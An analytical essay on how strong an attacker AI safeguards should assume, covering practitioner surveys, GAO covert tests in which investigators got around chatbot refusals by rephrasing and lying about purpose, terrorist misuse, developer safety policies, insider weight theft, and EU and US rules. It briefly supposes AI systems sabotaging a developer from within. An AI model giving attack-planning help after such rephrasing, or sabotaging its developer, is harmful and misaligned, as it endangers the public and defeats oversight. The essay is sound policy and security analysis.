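Whether researchers give attackers too much access is a factual question, and Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, put it to people who build AI systems for a living. They started from the six attacks that researchers had studied most:

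- poisoning, which corrupts training data to make a model worse
- backdoors, which plant a trigger that makes a model misbehave
- evasion, which alters an input to get a wrong answer
- model stealing, which copies a model by querying it
- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data
- attribute inference, which reveals sensitive features of that data

For each attack, the researchers listed what the attacker must know or be able to change. They then used an anonymous 43-question survey to ask practitioners which items on the list outsiders could access in one of the practitioners' own projects. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question.

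All six attacks were relevant to real systems. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all. Academic papers were mostly wrong about quantity. Those on poisoning and backdoors let the attacker alter an unrealistic share of the training data, and those on black-box evasion and model stealing allowed an unrealistic number of queries. Participants' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how exposed their systems were, so the restrictions on access may have had more to do with ordinary business practice than with a plan to stop such attacks.

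Grosse and colleagues say that companies need protection against the known attacks that require little data or few queries. They recruited their sample through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and turned away people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The survey measures access that people reported, not access that anyone tried to gain. It is therefore good evidence about a company's own fraud detector or sales forecast, but it has little bearing on a public chatbot, which anyone with an account can query repeatedly.

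### When robustness is worth its cost

An attack can be possible and still not be worth defending against. Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors from an ordinary model with the cost from a robust one. Their model has five variables:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
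- cₐ is the cost of an error caused by an attack.

They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The expected costs per input are then

Ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

Robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the robust model is cheaper only when the accuracy it loses, z, is less than A × p. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate (A) and 1% of inputs are attacks (p). The robust model must then lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying above 94.05%. This leaves out the cost of robust training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation. If robustness adds D to the cost of each prediction, an error must also cost more than D ÷ (A × p − z) for the robust model to be cheaper.

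The recommendation against robust models for most companies depends on p being small, and Raff and colleagues argue that it is, based on the circumstances of different businesses. Outsiders have little opportunity to evade a model that only employees use. A model trained on public data isn't worth stealing. White-box attacks require knowledge that few outsiders have, and engineers can often block an attack by other means, for instance by cryptographically signing the training data so that tampering can be detected. These are sensible judgements, but they aren't measurements of how often attacks happen.

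The cost ratio matters as much as the attack rate. When the costs are unequal, the same equations give a break-even loss of rpA ÷ (1 − p + rp), where r is cₐ ÷ cₙ. The table shows this loss, the most accuracy worth giving up, in percentage points when the ordinary model is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack error costs the same | Costs 10 times as much | Costs 100 times as much |
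|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Raff and colleagues accept that the ratio can be large. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. For a chatbot that helps someone build a bomb, the ratio could be far larger than any in the table. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and a successful attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even loss is 47.5 points. So the same model that implies most companies don't need robust systems could justify accepting a very large loss to defend a frontier chatbot, even if hardly any of its users are dangerous.

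### Four covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has tested chatbots against something close to a realistic attacker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16, 2026 and made public on November 18, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots a scenario involving a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

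Brinsa (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They used free individual accounts at first, then paid for higher usage limits on three of the services. Their rule was to stop when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

All four chatbots refused the opening prompts, which came from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. The investigators then improvised follow-up questions based on each chatbot's answers, using what GAO calls common techniques for getting around safeguards. In under 12 hours per platform, every chatbot gave them information that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. Two chatbots suggested a vehicle bomb, one a drone attack on the grid and one a firearms attack on the grid.

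A tester who stopped after the prewritten prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score. The tests therefore support the worst-case school's long-standing distrust of static attacks. They also show that adapting to a defense doesn't take much skill, since the investigators only had to keep rephrasing their prompts and didn't need the models' weights or a trained attacking model.

GAO was unusually careful about what counted as success. It consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies. Investigators visited suggested locations, photographed suggested materials and checked whether buying them would alert the authorities, though they built nothing and couldn't verify every step. "Viable" meant that someone could probably carry out plans made with the information. The plans had flaws, and one proposed attacking a convention center on a date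 when it had no event.

The tests can't show how often a real novice would succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO ran each platform only once. GAO also withheld which chatbot produced which result, so nobody can rank the four. The investigators played novices, but they had read the research literature and knew the usual ways past a refusal. GAO says the time required could vary with the user's experience.

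All four tests also used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group working from a search engine. GAO says the information wasn't new and that the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. That time saving would matter a great deal to anyone who judges severity by uplift, but these tests can't measure it.

All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the spring. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It said it layers its protections because it assumes any one can fail, and it conceded that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that it applies separate moderation policies to registered, paid accounts in the US, but attackers can buy such accounts,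 as the investigators did.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO's investigators still got what they wanted from the conversation as a whole. Both findings can be correct, since OpenAI graded individual answers and GAO graded the plan that came out of them, which is what a realistic attacker cares about.

Eykholt and colleagues want testers to count the surrounding system. That system did react, but only after the testing had ended, when one company suspended the covert account.

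### People who misuse chatbots

Some evidence suggests that real attackers are not very capable. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how underground cybercriminals are taking up generative AI. According to the news site CoinGeek's summary of the study, cybercriminals used it mostly for spam and nude images, with little sign of "supercharged hackers." The researchers also observe that cybercriminals rarely use highly complex attacks such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in a computer's memory.

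The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich found more serious use in Nigeria. In 2025 and 2026 she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram. They said that both of its main factions used AI for weapons, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools included the four chatbots GAO tested, as well as Meta AI and DeepSeek. Some of the uses involved help designing explosive devices. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

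The Boko Haram members who used AI chatbots weren't AI specialists, but they were more than casual users. In an interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich described dedicated units and organised training. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that foreign operatives did some of the teaching, on laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Chow's evidence consists of what former members remember and chose to tell her, and it can't establish how much the chatbots improved their weapons. Still, it suggests that assuming a lone amateur with a free account may underestimate even attackers with little technical skill.

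Less organised groups pool their knowledge as well. The German broadcaster DW cites an analysis by Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that combats online threats. They saw supporters of extremist groups sharing prompts, discussing how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

Developers have also recorded attackers with far more resources. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a highly sophisticated operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company detected in September 2025. The actors in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, include suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors, criminals and politically motivated individuals. Some were users in Houthi-held Yemen who tried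 to develop advanced missiles. They tested a guided rocket, but the test failed and they never fielded a working device, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026).

Descriptions of the typical attacker can differ widely because they draw on different groups. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This sounds much worse than the spam and nude images described by Hughes, Collier and Thomas because it is a share of accounts already banned for hacking, while they studied a whole criminal scene.

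### Attackers who hide, move and learn

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations that the company detected and stopped, and it describes them as notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Nobody has a list of the attackers who went unnoticed, so a test that copies the attackers in the report will leave out the most careful ones, who may also be the most dangerous.

Realists can answer part of this objection. Grosse and colleagues asked what outsiders could reach, which people can answer without catching any attackers. Testers could set the attacker's assumed access the same way, but they couldn't set skill or persistence this way, because they can learn about those only from attackers themselves.

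Attackers also respond to defenses. If a phishing detector learns to recognise blurred logos, phishers will try something else, and a test that included blurring will no longer reflect what they do. Attackers can also change targets, as the six chatbots in Juelich's interviews suggest. Eykholt and colleagues would reply that a defense doesn't need to stop everyone. In their view, each layer should hamper the attacker and give the defender time to react. A bank succeeds if a thief gives up and robs someone else, but a developer trying to prevent a bombing succeeds only if the other chatbots the attacker turns to are less helpful.

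Realists have a harder time dealing with how quickly attackers learn. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic concluded AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Chinese undergraduates ran one of the operations in the company's 2026 report, a workshop for software exploits. A threat model based on what students could do in 2024 would have missed them.

A realist can respond by assuming an attacker who has a current AI model, and perhaps next year's. This is consistent with the realist view, but it brings the realistic attacker closer to the strongest one, at least for frontier chatbots. For a company's internal forecasting model, which outsiders can't query, the realistic attacker is still much weaker than the strongest one. Raff and colleagues would keep worst-case testing because they see value in learning a model's limits in the laboratory, and they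 want realistic benchmarks as a separate line of research.

Keeping a realistic threat model up to date requires recent data on attackers, and developers hold much of that data. For example, the day after GAO's investigators tested with covert accounts, two companies deleted parts of those accounts' chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

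## The case for letting developers decide

Frontier developers already decide which attackers their own models must withstand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, whom the safeguards must stop, and who in the company may declare them good enough. The argument for leaving this choice to developers is that a company knows its product better than outsiders do, can correct mistakes quickly, and loses customers when it blocks harmless work. The obvious worry is that a company that wants to release its model may assume too weak an attacker.

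### Attackers in the companies' policies

All three policies start from the model's abilities. Under each, the company asks whom the model could help to cause a catastrophe and treats those people as the attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one, for novel weapons, concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors. Another threshold covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The attackers considered there include malicious insiders, up to and including the company's CEO, and teams backed by top-tier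 states.

Much of this is advice to the industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. For the two weapons thresholds, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. It expects to meet the industry standard for the lower threshold but won't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers." Earlier versions of its policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

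In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. These definitions implicitly leave out some attackers, such as an expert who wants to make a known agent. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally stating no level of assurance, which leaves unclear how strong an attack the safeguards should withstand.

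Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) covers misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It is most specific about attackers who might steal a model. The new security level for misuse risks adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It doesn't add measures against state attackers.

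| Company | Attackers at the lower level | Attackers left to a higher level or outside the standard | Who accepts the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals and small teams with basic technical training | Well-resourced teams, states, malicious insiders | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic technical training | Experts developing new threats | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
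| Google DeepMind | For theft of a model, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | For theft of a model, states | An internal governance function |

None of the policies gives an outsider a veto. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, normally learn of a decision after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's decisions. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework calls the framework's governance section thin and says the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

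### What developers know and outsiders don't

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the first under Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), best illustrates the developers' case. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how Anthropic chose the attack it most wanted to prevent. Biosecurity experts had told the company that making a biological weapon is slow, requires skill and often fails, so a model would do most of its damage by helping someone repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker keep asking, rather than on blocking every dangerous fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It focused especially on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact, since a jailbreak that makes the model less capable gives an attacker little help.

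An outsider without this background might fail the product for revealing the formula or pass it for refusing, and in either case would miss the danger that concerned the experts. Outsiders also struggle to judge the layers behind the model. At launch, Anthropic had classifiers that screened prompts and replies in real time, slower but more accurate monitors that checked conversations afterwards, a bug bounty for people who reported jailbreaks, and contractors who watched public forums and black markets for new ones. A red team that attacks the classifiers for a week learns little about how quickly the company would notice a real attacker and close the account.

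Developers can also respond faster than any rule-making process. Anthropic planned to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a jailbreak, depending on its severity, which the company rates on its own scale. When tests of an upcoming model called Astra showed a jump in hacking ability in August 2026, OpenAI acted within days. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Developers can revise their policies quickly too. Anthropic's went through nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026.

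The largest developers may now also be the best at imitating attackers. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, starting with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but an outside tester with public tools would struggle to match such a system.

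Developers also bear the consequences of defenses that are too strict. Classifiers block some legitimate work by mistake and use extra computing power. Both affect Anthropic directly, and it responded by restricting the first version to biological weapons and exempting vetted users from some of the blocking. A regulator that assumed too strong an attacker wouldn't lose subscriptions or hear complaints from microbiologists whose work was blocked.

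This last argument is weaker than it looks. A developer bears most of the commercial cost of blocking too much but only a fraction of the harm from a successful attack, which falls mainly on the victims, so it has a reason to assume too weak an attacker. Companies do sometimes accept a loss for safety. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. But the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

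### From testers' hours to expected harm

If developers choose the attacker's assumed strength, it would help to require them to show how they derived it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. Testers attack the safeguards and record how much effort it takes to get the model's help with harmful requests. The developer enters these measurements into an "uplift model," which estimates how many people that effort would deter and how much harm the rest would do with the model's help. The developer then compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept, and repeats the calculation after release as new jailbreaks and patches appear.

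Unlike the strict test, this method gives a defense credit for the effort it takes to break. A stripped-down version of the calculation is

Expected harm per year = N × P(T > B) × u × h

N is the number of would-be attackers in a year, T is the time each is willing to spend, and B is the barrier, meaning the hours it takes to get past the safeguards. The model's help raises an attacker's chance of success by u, and a successful attack does harm h.

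The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers a year, and the time each will spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours. The share willing to spend more than B hours is then e^(−B/20). If testers needed 100 hours to break the defenses, e^(−5) or 0.67% of attackers would persist that long, which is about 7 people. If the model's help raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is about 67 deaths a year. A developer that had set its limit at 100 expected deaths a year would release the model.

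Now suppose the testers were only half as efficient as real attackers. The true barrier is then 50 hours, and e^(−2.5), or 8.2%, of attackers get through. That is about 82 people and 821 expected deaths, far over the limit. Overestimating the testers' efficiency by a factor of two therefore makes the estimated number of deaths about twelve times too low.

Other assumptions matter just as much:

| Invented scenario | Attackers who get past | Expected deaths a year |
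|---|---|---|
| 100-hour barrier | 7 | 67 |
| Real attackers twice as efficient as testers | 82 | 821 |
| 100-hour barrier, but 5% of attackers will spend 210 hours on average and the rest 10 | 31 | 311 |
| 100-hour barrier, but a jailbreak that takes an hour to copy is public for one week | 25 | 249 |
| The same jailbreak is public for three months | 243 | 2,429 |

The third row has the same average patience as the first, 20 hours, but a small group of determined people more than quadruples the toll. The organised units that former Boko Haram members described would belong to that group. The last two rows assume that attackers arrive evenly through the year. They support the developers' case, because the difference between 25 and 243 comes entirely from how quickly someone notices and fixes the jailbreak, and only the developer can fix it.

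Real testers probably do fall short of real attackers in some cases. Google DeepMind acknowledges a similar problem with measuring what a model can do. Its framework notes that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than the company puts into assessing risk, and its answer is to evaluate conservatively. In the example, a developer that wanted to stay under 100 deaths would need a barrier that took its testers 92 hours to break if they matched the attackers, or 184 hours if it feared they were half as good.

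The case for letting developers decide is much stronger for some terms in the formula than for others. Developers can measure B and shorten the life of a public jailbreak. They have no special knowledge of N, the number of people who want to build such a weapon, and intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate it. Knowing the product also doesn't qualify a company to decide how many expected deaths the public should accept.

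### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

Uplift is what an attacker gains beyond the other available tools, so a developer's calculation depends on its competitors. Suppose a rival's equally capable model takes only 5 hours to break. Of the 1,000 hypothetical attackers, 779 can break it and get help. The first developer could then cut its own barrier from 100 hours to 5 without adding any harm by this measure. The rival could reason the same way about a third company.

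The policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all leave some room for considering rivals' weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy lets the company consider, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, that similarly capable public models have few protections. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic says it separates its own plans from its advice to the industry because, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also requires its board and the Trust to approve the risk report themselves when a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, a check the other companies could copy.

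The reasoning is honest, and a developer that is alone in having strong safeguards may prevent little harm. But no single company can fix the problem by choosing well how strong an attacker to assume.

### The insiders Anthropic left out in May 2025

Anthropic changed which attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers shortly before it needed to meet that standard, giving its critics a test case. The standard concerns theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

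Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, required high protection against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, internal employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out both state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm.

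This list was identical to the one in version 2.1, from March, but the footnote to "internal employees" had changed. In March, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." In May it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, and it defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The list still included other employees, but no longer those best placed to steal the weights.

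Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard eight days later. The next day the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published his objections, which appear in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He accused Anthropic of weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what share of the staff could get the access in question, and guessed that it might be high. He also doubted that Anthropic could still be well protected against organised criminals, whom the standard supposedly covered, because they commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

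Greenblatt suspected that the security measures Anthropic had ready met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaking its own policy before it changed the footnote. He had no direct evidence, and he listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. He also thought that most other companies had worse policies.

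Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in its log of policy updates and gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, the company feared that many people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It thought that few employees could steal the weights and that those employees had little effect on the risk. For models that could automate a junior researcher's work, it worried about the AI sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

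The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. One thief is less likely to arm thousands of amateurs than a prompt posted online. But Anthropic's own report on the ASL-3 protections says that stolen weights would give an attacker the persistent, unmonitored access the company feared. Greenblatt noted that someone might also steal a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread. He argued that a hostile or less careful group could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, a danger the company's explanation doesn't address.

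A developer can exclude an attacker from its standard and still defend against that attacker. Anthropic required any employee who needed access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. These measures make theft harder for the insiders that the footnote excluded. They may have been enough to satisfy the March wording, but Anthropic no longer had to show that they were.

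The added risk may well have been small, but that depends largely on how many people had access, which the company knew and its critics didn't. The timing was also hard to defend, because even a justified change looks like an excuse when the company needs it for a release the following week. The online publication Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a separate complaint about the same release, that Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise about the next safety level, ASL-4.

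In a later post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he would rather a company break its commitments openly than change its policy silently right before a release. If he meant the footnote, "silently" is too strong, because Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog. Greenblatt found the change within days and thanked Anthropic for keeping a changelog. The record let outsiders object, though only after the decision.

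The current policy has no such list. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used the safety levels only to describe protections it already has, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. At the lower weapons threshold, it now recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights" and doesn't mention insiders. It does address them at the threshold for automated AI research, where a developer should make a strong argument that even employees with the highest access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe.

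Anthropic has since said that it has reached that threshold, in a stock market filing of November 10 quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company bases this on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. Eighteen months after the footnote, Anthropic again treats an employee with access to the weights as an attacker to plan for, at least in its recommendations to the industry. Its own plan is to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

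In a June proposal for governments, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and asked for a law requiring the largest developers to use independent evaluators. But the developer would still write the risk report, including the threat models, so the evaluator would comment on an attacker the developer had already chosen. Vendors similarly write their own security targets in older certification schemes.

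## The case for letting public authorities decide

The main argument for letting a public authority set the attacker's assumed strength is that most of the harm from a successful attack falls on people who have no contract with the developer and no say in its safety policy. Customers who dislike the policy can cancel their subscriptions, but that doesn't protect the victims of a weapon built with a chatbot's advice, who may never have used a chatbot. Governments already decide how much risk the public should bear from aircraft, medicines and dams, and voters can remove a government that decides badly.

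Governments also know things about attackers that companies don't. Police and intelligence agencies run informants, intercept messages and investigate failed plots. Their information is incomplete, but it covers people who have never opened an account with the developer.

A common standard would also stop companies from competing by assuming weaker attackers. In the earlier invented example, one company's 100-hour barrier prevented nothing because 779 of the 1,000 would-be attackers could get help from a rival's model that took only 5 hours to break. Requiring both companies to reach 100 hours would cut that number to about 7. But the rule has to cover every capable model, because a single model outside it that takes 5 hours to break, perhaps one from another country, would bring the number back to 779.

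### Attackers in the EU Cybersecurity Act

European law has described attackers by their skill and resources since 2019. The Cybersecurity Act, as consolidated in February 2025 (European Union, 2025), sets up a system for certifying digital products and services at basic, substantial and high assurance levels.

| Level | Attacks the evaluation must address | Minimum evaluation | Who issues the certificate |
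|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Known basic risks, with no attacker described | A review of the technical documents | An accredited body, though some schemes let the manufacturer declare compliance itself |
| Substantial | Known risks, and attackers with limited skills and resources | A check for publicly known vulnerabilities and a test that the security functions work | An accredited body |
| High | State-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources | The same checks to a higher standard, plus penetration testing | A national authority, or a body acting with its approval or on its behalf |

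The act's decisive phrase for the top level is "actors with significant skills and resources," according to the copy in Prighter's *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*. The accompanying recital, in Prighter's *Recital 90* (2025), calls for tests of resistance to elaborate attacks by such actors.

Those words alone are too vague to test against, since "significant" might describe a competent criminal or a military hacking unit. The European Commission supplies the detail by adopting a scheme for each type of product. Its first scheme takes its scores for attack potential from Common Criteria, an older international system. A public body therefore defines the possible attackers before any manufacturer applies. But certification is voluntary unless another law requires it, so a manufacturer can often choose which of those attackers its product is tested against, or skip certification. The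 act also defines an assurance level as an indication of how thoroughly a product was evaluated, which does not measure how secure the product is.

The act also limits the authorities. A national authority must be independent of the companies it supervises and keep its certification work strictly separate from its supervision. At least two other member states and the Commission review its work at least once every five years. If it issues certificates at the high level, they check whether its staff have the right expertise. Companies must report vulnerabilities discovered after certification, and the authority can withdraw a certificate if the product no longer complies.

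### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is much less specific about attackers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety equipment, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. The article lists kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but doesn't mention the attacker's skill, budget or access. It therefore covers the attacker's goal but omits most of the other five parameters of a threat model.

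CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are meant to supply the missing details. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. In 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish the main ones by the end of 2026.

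The delay was a major reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, had moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. For now, a developer preparing for Article 15 has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means. Most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance once the duties apply.

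Under the AI Act, a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme can count as evidence that a high-risk system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A scheme written for AI could therefore reuse the Cybersecurity Act's existing descriptions of attackers, but its drafters would still have to decide what a skilled attacker can do to a model.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

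Separate rules already apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls took effect on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

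On theft and sabotage, the code requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security must withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the appropriate security measures depend on this goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the code requires specific measures against insiders, such as background checks. The public text therefore sets a minimum list of attackers, and the company decides how capable to assume each one is.

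Anthropic's 2025 footnote shows how much difference this division of work would make. A signatory couldn't leave insiders out of its security goal, but it might still try to exclude "sophisticated" ones, because the code doesn't specify how skilled or well placed the assumed insider must be. If that exclusion changed its safety framework, the company would have to explain how and why in a changelog and give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. An official could then ask how many employees had access to the weights, a question that outside critics had no power to make Anthropic answer.

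The rule on misuse requires developers to test with state-of-the-art elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to bring out everything a model can do. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic misusers could manage. This combines the two views of the attacker by making the realistic misuser a minimum that testers are supposed to exceed. Safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks and against attempts to remove them by retraining.

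Developers fill in the remaining details. The code requires them to consider certain risks for every model, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they write the scenarios that determine who the misusers are. They also set, and must justify, their own risk levels and the criteria for accepting them. The AI Office can challenge the result, and following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so the public authority has a real check on the developers' initial choices.

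The code also makes some duties depend on other companies' models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote an example framework of how a developer might follow the code. Its security measures don't apply to a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, because a thief has little reason to steal such a model. But a developer's duty to protect its model can disappear when someone releases a more capable open one.

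### The American order of June 2026

The United States has taken a more secretive approach. On June 2, 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which tells several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company might learn its result without seeing the test.

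The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, which may be earlier than public release. Press reports, such as SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), tend to describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

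Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that the administration would have needed a new law or an existing power to lawfully require approval anyway, and the order doesn't invoke one.

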